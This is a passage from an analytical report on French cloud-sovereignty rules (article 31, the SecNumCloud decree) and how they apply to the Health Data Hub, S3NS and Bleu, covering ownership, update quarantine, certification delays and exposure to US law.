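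The decree allows existing projects an exemption of up to 18 months if a compliant service is available in France. If none is available, the exemption lasts one year and can be renewed until one is. A project could therefore stay on an uncertified US cloud for years if ministers keep finding that no compliant service is available.

The French government's *Draft Decree on the protection of strategic and sensitive data*, the version it sent to Brussels, listed five considerations for judging whether an alternative is acceptable: whether the service meets the administration's needs, its price, its security, the terms for leaving it, and how much control the administration keeps over its own systems. If the final decree kept price as a consideration, a ministry could argue that certified services cost too much. The draft also excluded classified systems and the intelligence services. The final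 decree may differ on these points, since it names six public interest groups and the draft named ten.

### Which text created the duty

The last text in the series is an order approving version 3.2 of ANSSI's requirements. The prime minister signed it on 12 August 2026, and it took effect on 22 August. According to Clubic's *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (2026), this order turned a recommendation into a legal obligation. Alliancy's *Numspot qualifie son IaaS, OVHcloud ajoute une troisième offre* (2026) instead attributes the stricter requirements to article 31 and the April decree, and does not mention the order.

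Alliancy's account fits the legal texts better. Article 31 created the duty to protect the data, and the decree made the certificate the way to prove compliance. The order settled which version of the requirements providers must meet, without changing the text of that version. But Clubic has a point about timing, because the decree relied on requirements from ANSSI. Before August, a ministry could have argued that no approved version existed, and it can no longer do so.

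### Hospitals and local authorities

These rules do not cover all sensitive public data. A public hospital such as the one in Lyon is not normally a state administration or operator, so article 31 probably doesn't apply to it. Companies that host health data follow separate, less strict rules. A decree of March 2026 restricts where they may store the data, according to *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), a note by the legal department of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP). Restricting the location does little to protect the data from a US warrant.

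The state has put €75 million into hospitals' health data warehouses, databases that pool patients' records for research. In November 2026 the Court of Auditors acknowledged progress but regretted that the work on sovereignty was incomplete, according to *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026).

Towns and regions are also outside article 31. A Senate bill originally required every public buyer to exclude foreign law for all public data, with no exemptions. The Senate's law committee feared that this would discriminate by nationality and raise costs, because sovereign services are noticeably more expensive. The Senate limited the bill to sensitive data and left out municipalities with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants. In February 2026 the National Assembly's law committee extended the bill to more local bodies again and capped exemptions at 18 months. If the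 bill becomes law in roughly this form, many more buyers will need certified services.

### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub (Plateforme des données de santé) is the only body that article 31 covers by name. A law of July 2019 created it to give researchers a single point of access to health data without patients' names. Its most important source is the national health data system, which includes the public health insurer's reimbursement records.

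The French authorities put the platform on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. According to a Health Data Hub presentation (2024), they chose it after a study, completed in February 2019, that compared providers on security, functions, performance, cost and deadlines. They held no call for tenders, on the grounds that only Microsoft had the technical capacity, according to a question to the government by Philippe Juvin, a member of parliament. In March 2021 Anticor, an anti-corruption association, complained to the national financial prosecutor, alleging favouritism.

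France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had a different objection: it declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full national dataset because of the reach of US law, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. The CNIL did grant an authorisation, so CommentCaMarche's *Adieu Microsoft* (2026) can't be quite right that it always opposed hosting the data on a non-European cloud. Opponents challenged that authorisation before the Conseil d'État, which accepted in late March 2026 that US law created a risk but found the Hub's safeguards sufficient.

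The courts did not force Microsoft out, but the Hub had to work without a full copy of its main dataset. In 2025 the digital minister, Clara Chappaz, told parliament that the national health data was not in the Hub because the Hub had no sufficiently secure host, according to a transcript published by the Assemblée nationale. The dispute kept most of this data away from Microsoft, but it also considerably hindered the research that the Hub was meant to support.

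Replacing Azure also took longer than planned. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* reported a call for tenders for a sovereign host due to be running by summer 2026. The government considered an interim solution but judged it unsatisfactory, according to Next's *Scaleway remporte l’hébergement des données de santé à la place de Microsoft* (2026). In February 2026, the government promised that before the end of the year it would begin moving the platform to a host that met the SecNumCloud requirements.

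The Hub chose its new host from "Nuage public" (public cloud), a catalogue run by the state purchasing body UGAP. The Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced on 23 April that it had spent two and a half months comparing providers against more than 350 technical requirements. Every bid met only some of its needs. It picked Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad, and said that some of the security options it needed still had to be built. The 2019 argument that only Microsoft could do the job may therefore have been partly right. But the Hub never tested that argument with an open competition, and seven years later it was willing to help a French provider fill the gaps.

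The Hub chose Scaleway six days after the decree took effect, although Scaleway did not have the certificate. Scaleway had entered the certification process in January 2025, according to ChannelNews' *Scaleway choisi pour héberger le Health Data Hub dans un cloud souverain*, and it acknowledges that this contract requires the certificate. Clubic reported on 1 December 2026 that Scaleway still lacked the certificate.

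The Hub expects to manage its own copy of the main national database between late 2026 and early 2027. If certification takes the usual two to three years, Scaleway will get its certificate between January 2027 and January 2028. Free Pro, another Iliad subsidiary, expected certification to take 18 to 24 months, but it took almost 35. At that pace, Scaleway would finish in late 2027, and the Hub would have to postpone its copy or rely on an exemption.

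### How much the state buys, and from whom

Orders through UGAP's catalogue are the best available measure of demand. Public bodies ordered more than €253 million of cloud services through it in five years, according to figures that Renan Choyer of ANSSI gave in July 2026 and LeMagIT reported. They ordered €84 million in 2025 and €52 million in the first half of 2026. If the second half is similar, orders will grow by roughly a quarter over the year.

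These sums are small, with the 2025 orders equal to about 0.14% of the European cloud market in 2024, which Synergy Research Group put at €61 billion. They also overstate demand for certified services, because the catalogue includes uncertified ones and lists AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle alongside French providers. French providers account for 70% of sales, but not all of their services are certified either. However, the figures exclude anything public bodies buy outside the catalogue.

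A protected market of some tens of millions of euros a year is too small to worry a US hyperscaler, but it matters much more to a French provider deciding whether to seek certification, especially if it grows. Demand may also come from rules outside article 31. In August 2026 the budget ministry said that companies' data on the state-approved platforms for electronic invoicing would be hosted under SecNumCloud, according to KultureGeek's *Facturation électronique et piratage* (2026).

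The supply of certified services is growing slowly. In February 2026 Latombe counted 11 certified providers and 14 applications under review, and there were still 11 providers in July. On 1 September Numspot obtained a certificate for its computing, storage and network services, and OVHcloud obtained its third. Free Pro followed on 1 December, bringing the total to just under 15 providers by Clubic's count.

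A provider's certificate may cover only part of what a ministry needs. Numspot's does not yet cover its managed services, such as ready-made tools for data and AI, so a customer that wants to use only the certified service must build and run those tools itself. A French provider may also use foreign software. In 2024 Free Pro was building its service on software from VMware, which the US company Broadcom had bought the year before.

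## S3NS: Google's cloud run by Thales

S3NS is a French company that runs Google's cloud software in three data centres near Paris. Thales, the French defence and technology group, controls it, and Google has a minority stake. S3NS received the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025, before its Microsoft counterpart, Bleu.

S3NS sells two products with similar names. CRYPT3NS adds encryption to Google's ordinary public cloud. PREMI3NS runs on separate machines that S3NS operates itself, and only PREMI3NS has the certificate.

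### Who owns S3NS

Thales and Google agreed on a partnership in October 2021, three months after the French government published its cloud doctrine. When Thales set up S3NS in 2022, it described the company as based in Paris, governed by French law and fully controlled by Thales. ANSSI's certificate, *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025), gives the company's registered name as Thales Cloud Sécurisé.

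Thales has full control of S3NS but does not own all of it. In February 2026 Hélène Bringer, the president of S3NS, said that Google's share was well below SecNumCloud's 24% ceiling and that Google had no vote in running the company, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud public*. A month later, *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) gave an analyst's estimate of about 20%. Bringer's description suggests that the true figure may be lower, but either would be within the limit set by ANSSI.

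Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* describes the governance differently: both Thales and Google are observers without voting rights. That can't be true of every governing body in the company, because Thales could not control S3NS without votes somewhere. The description may apply only to a single committee.

Google's stake presumably entitles it to part of any profits. The stake can't give Google a veto or the power to appoint most of the managers, since SecNumCloud forbids both. Google has more influence as the supplier than as a shareholder. S3NS can only offer services that Google has built and adapted, and it revises its 18-month plan for new services every six months to fit Google's own product planning.

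### What Google supplies and what S3NS runs

Google normally both writes and operates its cloud software. Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, said that Google had put thousands of engineers to work adapting its platform so that another company could run it, according to LeMagIT's *S3NS annonce l’obtention de la qualification SecNumCloud* (2025).

Google markets the adapted platform as Google Cloud Dedicated and describes it as a standalone copy, physically and logically separate from the public cloud. The billing system is also separate. The local partner alone controls both the systems that decide who can log in and the master keys on which the rest of the encryption depends. The partner's staff also handle maintenance and customer support, and Google's operators have no direct access.

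S3NS has nearly 200 employees. Its data centres contain more than 10,000 pieces of equipment, mostly servers, storage units and network switches, along with Nvidia's H100 processors for AI work. Bringer prefers to call the service a "trusted" cloud and concedes that its hardware is not sovereign (Bada, 2026, *« Nous devons respecter les lois américaines »*).

### How an update gets into service

A gateway called the boundary proxy stands between Google and S3NS, and nothing passes through it in either direction unless S3NS reviews and approves it. Google therefore can't install software updates at S3NS by itself, as it can on its own cloud. This applies even when an update repairs a flaw in the program that divides each server into virtual computers.

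S3NS diverts the new version to a quarantine zone, a separate copy of the cloud with no customer data in it. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes the next steps. Automated tools open each binary (a program in the form that a machine runs) and check it against security criteria. S3NS then runs the new version and compares its behaviour with the previous version's. After these checks, S3NS decides whether to let the update into the system that customers use. If it does, its own staff install the update.

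S3NS can refuse any update, but if one combined a fix for a flaw with something suspicious, refusing it would leave customers exposed to the flaw while S3NS questioned Google. Refusing for long would be even harder, because later versions usually build on earlier ones.

Thales says about five million system components are updated each year, or nearly 14,000 a day. S3NS has 200 people, so they can examine only a tiny fraction of the changes and have to rely on automated tests to select which ones.

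Such tests should be fairly good at catching sudden changes. If a storage program starts contacting an unfamiliar address or reading files it never needed before, a comparison with the old version will probably show it. But a function that does nothing until a certain date would look normal in quarantine, and so would a small programming error that lets in anyone who knows about it.

Such an error can last for years even in Linux, the open-source operating system on which much of the cloud industry depends. In July 2026 the French provider OVHcloud described how it had dealt with Januscape, a critical flaw in the software that runs its virtual machines. The flaw had been in Linux for 16 years, according to *« Nous devrons faire mieux la prochaine fois »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), although anyone could read the code. Google's own platform has had far fewer outside readers, so there is little reason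 to expect inspectors to find its errors any sooner.

S3NS has access to Google's source code. Its chief executive, Cyprien Falque, said that the access is in real time and that his staff know how to audit the code when they have doubts about a critical part. This helps them investigate suspected problems, but only once they have a reason to suspect one.

It also matters whether the code that S3NS's staff read is the code they run. Google says the local operators build every component from source, which would ensure that it is. Thales says its staff open finished binaries from Google, in which case they would have to check that each binary matches its source. S3NS may build some components from source and receive the rest as binaries.

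S3NS's second defence is to control outgoing traffic. Falque said that hardware in the data centres monitors all communication with the outside and blocks leaks. That helps against spying but not against sabotage, because an update that made the system fail on a set date would not need to send anything out.

### The audit

ANSSI granted the certificate on 17 December 2025. According to Vuillard, the evaluation included more than 150 days of technical audit, much of it by an ANSSI-approved security firm, and two continuous months of on-site assessment. The evaluators' report ran to 1,089 pages, for a standard with about 1,200 checkpoints. These are the company's figures, but ANSSI had the report and would have noticed an exaggeration.

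The certificate covers infrastructure, platform and container services at once. A container packages an application with everything it needs to run, so that customers can move it between machines. Other providers had usually certified their infrastructure first and added platform services later.

ANSSI raised few reservations. Its evaluation seems to have been a serious audit of S3NS. In 150 days, auditors could test the access controls, the procedures and the quarantine zone, but they could not have read more than a sample of Google's code.

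S3NS also fell behind schedule. According to a question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, the service would not be running before the second half of 2024. Forrester later gave September 2025 as the expected date for the certificate. This delay came despite Google's engineers and Thales's money, which is relevant when judging smaller French providers that miss their dates.

### Services, prices and customers

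In February 2026 S3NS presented a catalogue of 27 certified services. Eighteen were infrastructure, such as virtual machines, storage and networking, three were for databases and data analysis, and six were tools for managing the rest. Falque estimated that the 27 services met 60 to 70% of customers' needs. He planned to add 23 services during 2026 and 18 in 2027, which would bring the total to 68 and meet 90% of needs. The plan did not include Google's office suite.

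Some of the 27 had fewer features than Google's originals. At the time of certification, S3NS's version of BigQuery, Google's system for analysing large datasets, could not hide individual columns from particular users. An insurer that wanted its analysts to see treatment costs but not patients' names would have had to separate the data some other way.

Falque expected new services to take about one month to certify, compared with six months for the existing ones. Patience gives the same reduction for the time between Google delivering a service and S3NS offering it to customers. The process is faster because the new services do not change the security model, so S3NS can do the risk analysis itself and present it to ANSSI without another full outside evaluation.

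That is a reasonable saving, though it relies more on the company's own judgement. The one-month figure was also a forecast, and Patience warned that more complex services, especially AI, could increase it again. In November, Bada still said that choosing the service meant getting new features later than on Google's public cloud.

Other software companies have begun to supply the finished applications that S3NS lacks. SAP, the German business software company, had announced a version of its products for S3NS by May. LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance* (2026) reports that ServiceNow, a US company whose software manages office workflows, joined SAP and OpenText on the platform in December. Thales will run ServiceNow's offering too.

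S3NS's premium over Google's public cloud has hardly changed. S3NS put it at 15 to 20% in December 2025. The figure in February was about 20%, and Bada again gave 15 to 20% in November. A customer with a €1 million annual Google bill would therefore pay up to €200,000 more. OVHcloud charges a similar premium for its own certified services, which suggests that most of the extra cost comes from certification and separate operation, regardless of who wrote the software.

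S3NS mainly wants organisations that have kept sensitive data in their own buildings, and Bringer argues that its cloud costs them less than consolidating several sites. The premium over Google is irrelevant to them because they were never going to use Google's public cloud for that data.

S3NS counted about 50 customers in December 2025, about 20 of them on CRYPT3NS. In February 2026 it had 68, but at least half were still evaluating the service and not yet paying for production use. By November more than 130 had reportedly signed, including the electricity company EDF and the insurers MGEN and AG2R La Mondiale. If the counts are comparable, the total almost doubled in nine months.

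Only about 14 of the February customers, a fifth of the total, were public bodies. Bringer blamed budgeting rules. French administrations receive money to buy equipment that lasts for years, and cloud bills that vary with use fit poorly into that system. The decree that made the certificate compulsory for the state's most sensitive data came two months later, so the public share may have risen since. Most of the early demand came from companies that article 31 does not cover, which were evidently willing to pay for protection without being required to.

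### If Google stopped supplying updates

If the US government forbade Google to supply S3NS, a French health insurer that keeps its members' records there would probably notice nothing on the first day. The S3NS servers can run without Google's system, and S3NS has the keys, the login systems and the staff. Failed machines would restart, and backups would run as usual.

Security would decline first. Within days or weeks, somebody would find a flaw in one of the platform's components. If the component was open source, the fix would probably be public, and S3NS could try to fit it into Google's version. That takes time even in good conditions. OVHcloud needed 11 days to patch about a million virtual machines against Januscape. If the flaw was in Google's own code, S3NS would have to write the fix itself.

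S3NS could do this for some flaws if it had kept a copy of the source code and had the right to change it. Doing it for the whole platform would be much harder. Google needed thousands of engineers just to make the software run outside the company, and S3NS has fewer than 200 people, most of whom presumably already work full-time keeping the service running.

Other parts would become outdated more slowly. New servers might need software that S3NS no longer received. Companies such as SAP would update their products for newer versions of Google's platform, and the S3NS version would fall behind. If the US measures also covered hardware, S3NS would run short of spare processors.

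Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, estimated in January 2026 that S3NS and Bleu could keep their services running for six to twelve months without updates, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance ou « d'obéissance » ?*. In November, Thales claimed up to twelve months. A serious flaw at the wrong moment could make that period much shorter.

A year is useful for negotiating an end to a political dispute, but it may be too short for customers to leave S3NS. Alice & Bob, a French quantum computing company, began evaluating S3NS in mid-2025 and expects to finish moving there in early 2027, even though it has only about 15 internal services and its engineers already knew Google's cloud. Customers would act with more urgency in an emergency, but more than 130 of them would be looking for a new provider at once, and the few other certified providers would need the capacity to take them.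 Customers that had built their systems around BigQuery would have to rewrite more than those that had rented plain virtual machines.

S3NS is trying to lengthen the period by listing the platform's software dependencies with Google and looking for replacements, preferably open source. It is unusual for a supplier to help a customer prepare to do without it, but the work also makes Google's product easier to sell.

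Strubel replies to critics that every cloud has this problem to some degree. French providers also use US processors, and the main libraries of open-source code are on US sites such as GitHub. He argues that nobody could maintain the whole set of cloud software alone. He is right that buying French doesn't remove the dependence, but S3NS is more dependent than a provider that uses open-source software. It relies on one company for most of its platform, while an open-source provider can share the work of repairing its software with thousands of others around the world. Stéfane Fermigier, who runs a French open-source company, adds that Strubel's side underrates Europe's own open-source developers, who get little support from governments.

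### Whether dependence creates legal exposure

Some critics think US technology brings US jurisdiction with it. Sylvain Rutten, a consultant who used to run cloud infrastructure at the French company Docaposte, argued in June 2025 that technical dependence can be enough, and that the United States treats potential access to data as equivalent to actual access. After S3NS got its certificate, he called such services a "cloud d'obéissance" (cloud of obedience). The Future of Technology Institute, a think tank, also holds that US law could reach such services, according to Boursorama's *Google Cloud et Thales lancent une offre de "cloud souverain" en Allemagne*.

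Bringer denies that S3NS is subject to the CLOUD Act. She points out that it is a French company with French staff, that Thales runs the data centres and that Google has no vote. S3NS says it would reject any request from the US government. Legal analyses commissioned by ANSSI found S3NS and Bleu immune in principle. Clubic's *Le patron de l'ANSSI répond aux critiques sur la qualification SecNumCloud* reports ANSSI's practical argument that Google has to obey a US order but has no customer data to hand over.

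Jai Haridas, Google's vice-president for sovereign cloud, told customers in Brussels in November 2026 that Google, as an American company, must respect American laws. For the most sensitive data, Google refers customers to S3NS.

If a US court ordered Google to produce an S3NS customer's records, the case would differ from the 1959 case about the bank's branch in Panama. The bank's head office only had to ask for the records, whereas S3NS would refuse if Google asked. To get them anyway, Google would have to get code through the quarantine zone undetected and then secretly extract the data through monitored connections. Calling this "control" would require a very broad reading of the word.

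Rutten's argument can't be dismissed entirely, though, because some US courts ask about practical ability. The easier it is to get something past the inspectors, the more practical ability Google has. The legal protection therefore depends on how well the quarantine zone works as well as on who owns the shares.

Intelligence orders are more worrying than warrants because they are secret, as Kabouya points out in *SecNumCloud, S3NS et la peur américaine*. Kabouya cites a 2022 legal study, by or for the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, which found that the risk from foreign law is real but not automatic. It depends on who holds the capital, who has rights of control and how autonomous the operator really is. S3NS does well on the first two. It is autonomous from day to day, but that autonomy is limited to about a year.

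The US government could also send an order to Thales, which has subsidiaries in the United States. A US court might well lack jurisdiction, because an insurer's records in Paris have little to do with what Thales sells in America. But the government could still threaten the group's American business, and Bringer's points about Google's role don't reduce that risk.

Rutten's argument is strongest on supply, because no shareholders' agreement can stop Washington from cutting off Google's updates. ANSSI accepts that this dependence exists and says SecNumCloud is not meant to cover it. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a service with that weakness should carry a state certificate of trust.

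### The German region

In February 2026 Falque said there was demand for S3NS in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but not enough to justify data centres in each country. Foreign customers could use the ones near Paris. On 20 May, Thales and Google announced a second cloud of the same kind in Germany.

A new German company will run it, with German staff and managers, many of them from Thales's existing business there. Unlike S3NS, the new company belongs entirely to Thales, according to the joint announcement by Google Cloud (2026) and Thales. Google was evidently willing to supply its software without owning any of the operator, which suggests that its stake in S3NS is not essential to the arrangement and that it expects to earn money mainly from supplying the technology.

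Falque hopes the German service will bring in several hundred million euros within a few years. That is much more than French public bodies order through the state's catalogue in a year, so he must be counting on banks, insurers and other regulated companies as well as governments. SAP's head of sovereignty, Martin Mertz, welcomed the plan and reported very strong demand for SAP's software on S3NS, according to LeMagIT's *S3NS ouvre une « région » en Allemagne, aussi pour la continuité d’activité* (2026).

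The French and German clouds will serve as backups for each other. If a fire or a power failure stopped the data centres near Paris, a customer could resume work in Germany. The backup would be of little use in a dispute with the US government, because both clouds run the same Google software and would lose updates at the same time. Alliancy's *Thales et Google Cloud étendent leur cloud « souverain » à l’Allemagne* notes that the announcement did not satisfy critics on this point.

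Thales wants the German service to meet C5, Germany's cloud security standard, and C3A, a newer German framework on sovereignty. It also intends to seek SecNumCloud for both regions, which would spare companies operating in both countries some duplicate paperwork. By November 2026 the software was running in three data centres near Berlin. Thales had submitted its compliance file to the German cybersecurity office on 1 October and expected certificates in early 2027, shortly after the planned commercial opening at the end of 2026.

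## Bleu: Microsoft's cloud run by Orange and Capgemini

Bleu is a French company that runs Microsoft's software in data centres in France. It belongs to the telecoms group Orange and the IT services company Capgemini. Unlike S3NS, it has no American shareholder, and it sells office software (Microsoft 365) as well as infrastructure. It is also well behind S3NS. Bleu opened fully to customers only in October 2026 and apparently still had no SecNumCloud certificate on 1 December.

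### Who owns Bleu

Capgemini and Orange (2021) announced Bleu in May 2021, ten days after the French government presented its cloud strategy. They said only that they would be the "majority investors", which did not rule out a minority stake for Microsoft. A year later Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann, described Bleu as "100% owned by French shareholders", according to IT Voice's *Capgemini and Orange announce that Bleu will start engaging with customers* (2022).

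The European Commission's *Case M.10855* (2023), which cleared the joint venture under EU merger rules, confirms that Orange and Capgemini each hold 50% of the capital and votes, and that Microsoft has no shares or board seat.

Google owns part of S3NS, though perhaps less than the 20% that one analyst estimated in 2026. InformatiqueNews' *Le Cloud de confiance Bleu se prépare pour la fin 2024* put the stake at under 8% in January 2024 and reported that a Google employee sat on the board as an observer, with no vote or veto. A shareholder in that position can't instruct anyone, so the difference in ownership between S3NS and Bleu probably matters less than Bleu's marketing implies.

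The equal split between the founders may matter more. Each can veto Bleu's budget, business plan and choice of senior managers, so if the US government pressed one founder through its American business, that founder could not change Bleu's strategy without the other's consent. Such pressure is possible, since Capgemini works in about 50 countries and Orange's shares traded in New York as well as Paris when Bleu launched commercially. But, as with Thales, a US court would struggle to connect a French ministry's records with anything the founders do in America.

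### What the contract with Microsoft allows

Microsoft's influence comes from its licence. The European Commission's decision summarises the terms the companies had agreed on by June 2023. Microsoft would give Bleu the exclusive right to use its Azure cloud platform to provide sovereign cloud services to certain French customers. Bleu would also have the exclusive right to offer them Microsoft 365.

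These customers are "operators of vital importance", which the French state has designated as critical to the country, and "operators of essential services", a similar category from EU cybersecurity law. Ordinary businesses would apparently have to keep using Microsoft's public cloud, presumably because Microsoft did not want to compete for them against a cloud running its own software.

The Commission removed the contract's definition of eligible customers from the public version, so it is hard to tell how strict the limit is. When Capgemini and Orange (2024) launched Bleu commercially, they listed the state, public agencies, hospitals and regional authorities among its intended customers. Many of those bodies are not obviously operators of either kind, so the definition may be broader than the Commission's summary suggests.

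The exclusivity also creates lock-in. A hospital that wants Microsoft 365 on a sovereign cloud can't invite a second French operator to bid for the contract. It can threaten to switch to different software, but switching would mean retraining staff and converting files. Orange and Capgemini told the Commission that competitors could form partnerships with Google or Amazon, or use French technology. That is true, but it doesn't help a customer whose staff depend on Microsoft's programs.

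The Commission called the licence "indispensable" for Bleu to operate but concluded that Microsoft would have no decisive influence, partly because the licence was long-term and Microsoft could not easily threaten not to renew it. (The public version omits the length and the renewal terms.) The Commission also reasoned that ANSSI would refuse to certify Bleu if Microsoft had any influence over it, so the certification requirement was already shaping the company years before any evaluator examined the service.

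The Commission's reasoning is sound for merger law, where the question is whether Microsoft could run Bleu as a business. It does not address US government orders. A long licence obliges Microsoft to keep supplying Bleu, but Microsoft would still have to obey a US export ban.

### How Bleu is separated from Microsoft

The founders promised in 2021 that Bleu's data centres would be in France and "strictly separated" from Microsoft's global infrastructure, and that only Bleu's own staff in France would run them. They later told the Commission that Bleu would own, operate and manage the infrastructure.

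Bleu still needs a way to bring in new software. The 2022 announcement promised customers regular updates with Microsoft's improvements. To get the certificate, Bleu must put each new version through the same kind of quarantine as S3NS. ANSSI has already evaluated those arrangements at S3NS, but Bleu's remain promises until ANSSI makes its decision.

The separation matters more because Bleu offers Microsoft 365. If a ministry moves its email to Bleu, the mail system has to read messages to search them and filter out spam. Encryption keys held by the ministry therefore give little protection, which depends mainly on who runs the servers. Microsoft would have no direct access to the mailboxes if the separation works as the founders describe.

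Losing Microsoft's updates could also do more damage to an email system than to an archive. An email system accepts messages from strangers all day, which gives attackers many chances to exploit an unpatched flaw. The period that email could safely run without updates could well be shorter than the six to twelve months that ANSSI's director general estimated for Bleu and S3NS as a whole.

### Promised dates and actual ones

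Bleu has missed most of the dates its founders announced.

| Step | Date promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the company | 2022 | EU merger clearance in June 2023 |
| Start preparing customers | End of 2022 | January 2024 |
| Open the first services | 2024 | General availability in October 2026 |
| Obtain SecNumCloud | 2025, then the first half of 2026, then the end of 2026 | Apparently still without it on 1 December 2026 |

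The January 2024 announcement set a 2025 target for the certificate. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* later reported that approval was due in the first half of 2026. By March 2026, Bleu's president, Jean Coumaros, hoped for approval at the end of the year, according to LeMagIT's *Bleu*.

Merger clearance is the best-documented cause of delay. The founders had made their 2022 dates conditional on regulatory approval, but they did not formally notify the Commission of the joint venture until 2 May 2023. The Commission cleared it less than six weeks later, on 12 June, so its formal review accounts for little of the lost time. The companies may have spent part of the time before notification in informal talks with Commission officials. They were also still negotiating with Microsoft. Two years after the announcement, they had a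 term sheet summarising the main terms but had not signed the licence.

Bleu also started the certification process late. It passed J0, the formal application, in April 2025, 15 months after its commercial launch. According to ChannelNews, it reached J1 in November 2025, which allowed the technical and operational audits to begin. To get the certificate in 2025, as promised, Bleu needed to finish within about nine months of applying. The process usually takes two to three years, which would mean finishing between April 2027 and April 2028, so even the latest target looks optimistic.

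Orange had good reason to expect a longer wait. By June 2023 it had applied for a certificate for Cloud Avenue, its own infrastructure service. The process normally takes about 18 months, according to the Commission's decision, but Orange received the certificate in July 2025, at least 25 months after applying.

It is less clear why Bleu waited until 2025 to apply. The most likely explanation is that the platform was not ready, since Microsoft presumably had to adapt its software as extensively as Google did for S3NS. In 2023 Orange and Capgemini told the Commission that sovereign and ordinary cloud services were essentially the same technically, and that a provider of one could easily start offering the other. They were arguing that the two belonged to a single market, which helped their merger case. Bleu's progress since then suggests the switch is much harder than they said.

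Bleu had political support but was not certified quickly. In 2021 Guillaume Poupard, then ANSSI's director general, said the agency "enthusiastically welcomes" the project and that it met the requirements. It was odd for a certifier to say this before there was a service to examine. But more than five years later Bleu was apparently still uncertified, which suggests that ANSSI did not let the endorsement replace the evaluation.

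### What Bleu has been certified for

LSTI, an evaluation body, issued two certificates to Bleu in August 2026, ChannelNews reported. One is for ISO 27001 and covers hosting, maintenance and support. The other allows Bleu to host personal health data and covers all six activities in the French rules. The hospital in Lyon could therefore put patients' records on Bleu if it counts as an eligible customer. Neither certificate requires Bleu to meet SecNumCloud's ownership limits.

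Bleu was still waiting for its SecNumCloud certificate in the autumn. FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu*, written with one of Bleu's partners and online by mid-October, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date. When Free Pro got its certificate on 1 December, Alliancy's *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud et veut démocratiser l'hébergement souverain* named six other certified infrastructure providers, and Clubic's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* named five. Neither list included Bleu. The lists may be incomplete, and only ANSSI's catalogue is conclusive, but journalists would be unlikely to overlook the certification of Microsoft's French cloud.

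When the certificate comes, it may not cover everything Bleu sells. ChannelNews described the application as covering infrastructure, platform and container services. Microsoft 365 is software as a service, a separate category, and ANSSI certifies services one by one. The founders have presented the office suite as part of their certified offer from the beginning, so Bleu may be planning a later application for it, or the article may have left it out. A ministry that wants to move its email to Bleu because of article 31 should check that the certificate names Microsoft 365, not just the infrastructure under it.

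### What Bleu sells

On 22 October 2026 Bleu opened its services to all eligible customers, a stage known as general availability. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported several dozen services, with about a hundred due by the end of the year. None of Bleu's services had the certificate yet, whereas S3NS had 27 certified services in February. Bleu's total appears higher, but the two companies may count services differently.

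Bleu also rents out graphics processors for AI work. Coumaros said Bleu bought some at the start because Microsoft 365 can't run without them, and has since added more for customers who want to run their own AI models. Bleu plans to add Microsoft Foundry, which offers a selection of ready-made models, in 2027. It plans to add Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, later, but Coumaros gave no date.

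Other software companies are preparing to sell through Bleu. SAP launched an offer on the platform in March 2026 and expected about 80% of its tools to be available there by the end of the year. These include S/4HANA, its main accounting and operations software, and SuccessFactors, its personnel software. Customers could order immediately, but ChannelNews' *SAP s’appuie sur Bleu pour lancer son offre Sovereign Cloud en France* noted that the offer would make full sense only once Bleu had its SecNumCloud certificate.

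The US data company Snowflake has made a weaker commitment. Its *Un cloud souverain pour la France* announced that it intends to form a partnership with Bleu, under which a European partner would operate its software. Coumaros named Orange Business as part of the plan.

### Who has committed to it

Bleu's most prominent customer is Orange Business, the division of its parent company Orange that serves companies and public bodies. Orange Business has begun moving 70% of its internal IT infrastructure to Bleu, according to Converge Digest. It first sorted more than 400 applications by sensitivity. The less sensitive ones go to Bleu, and critical data goes to Cloud Avenue.

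This split is awkward for a service that its founders designed for sensitive data. The simplest explanation is that Cloud Avenue already had its certificate when Orange Business made the choice and Bleu did not. Orange has since obtained a second certificate, for a version of Cloud Avenue that gives each customer physically separate machines and can run across two data centres at once, according to ChannelNews' *Orange Business obtient une seconde qualification SecNumCloud pour Cloud Avenue*. Orange may therefore keep its critical data there even after ANSSI certifies Bleu. If it does, Bleu will find it harder to persuade a ministry to trust it with equally sensitive data.

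FrenchWeb reported that the first outside customers have started moving to Microsoft 365 on Bleu, but did not name them. Cloudiway, the software company that carries out these migrations, transfers mailboxes, files and shared workspaces, and also offers backups. As a partner, it has an interest in presenting the service as established.

A large contract with the French state would be better evidence of demand than migrations by an owner or announcements by suppliers. But article 31 gives ministries good reason to wait for the certificate before moving their most sensitive data, so Bleu probably loses some of the business it was created to win with each delay at ANSSI. Hospitals have less reason to wait, because the health-data certificate is enough for most of them, so they may be the first large public customers.

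### Delos, the German counterpart

In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud runs Microsoft's cloud for public authorities. Delos is therefore controlled by one European company, whereas Bleu's two parents have to agree. SAP also sells its own software to the same authorities, while on Bleu SAP is only one of several suppliers.

SAP treats Bleu and Delos as national counterparts. In September 2025 it announced a €20 billion investment in European sovereign cloud by 2035 and named Delos as a local partner. Six months later it added Bleu for France.

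A German authority choosing a cloud would look to C5 and C3A, the national frameworks that Thales wants its German service to meet. Delos presumably has to satisfy the same national cybersecurity office. Meeting C5 and C3A would not automatically qualify Delos to host French state data under article 31, because the French decree accepts a foreign certificate only if it is equivalent to SecNumCloud.

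## The sovereignty pledges of Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Most European customers of Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy from them directly rather than through S3NS, Bleu or Delos, so their protection from US orders depends largely on what the US companies have promised. All three US companies announced new or expanded promises between April and June 2025.

A sovereignty pledge can rest on a contract, the company's concern for its reputation, an outside audit, or a technical arrangement that leaves the company unable to comply with an order.

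### Microsoft's commitments of April 2025

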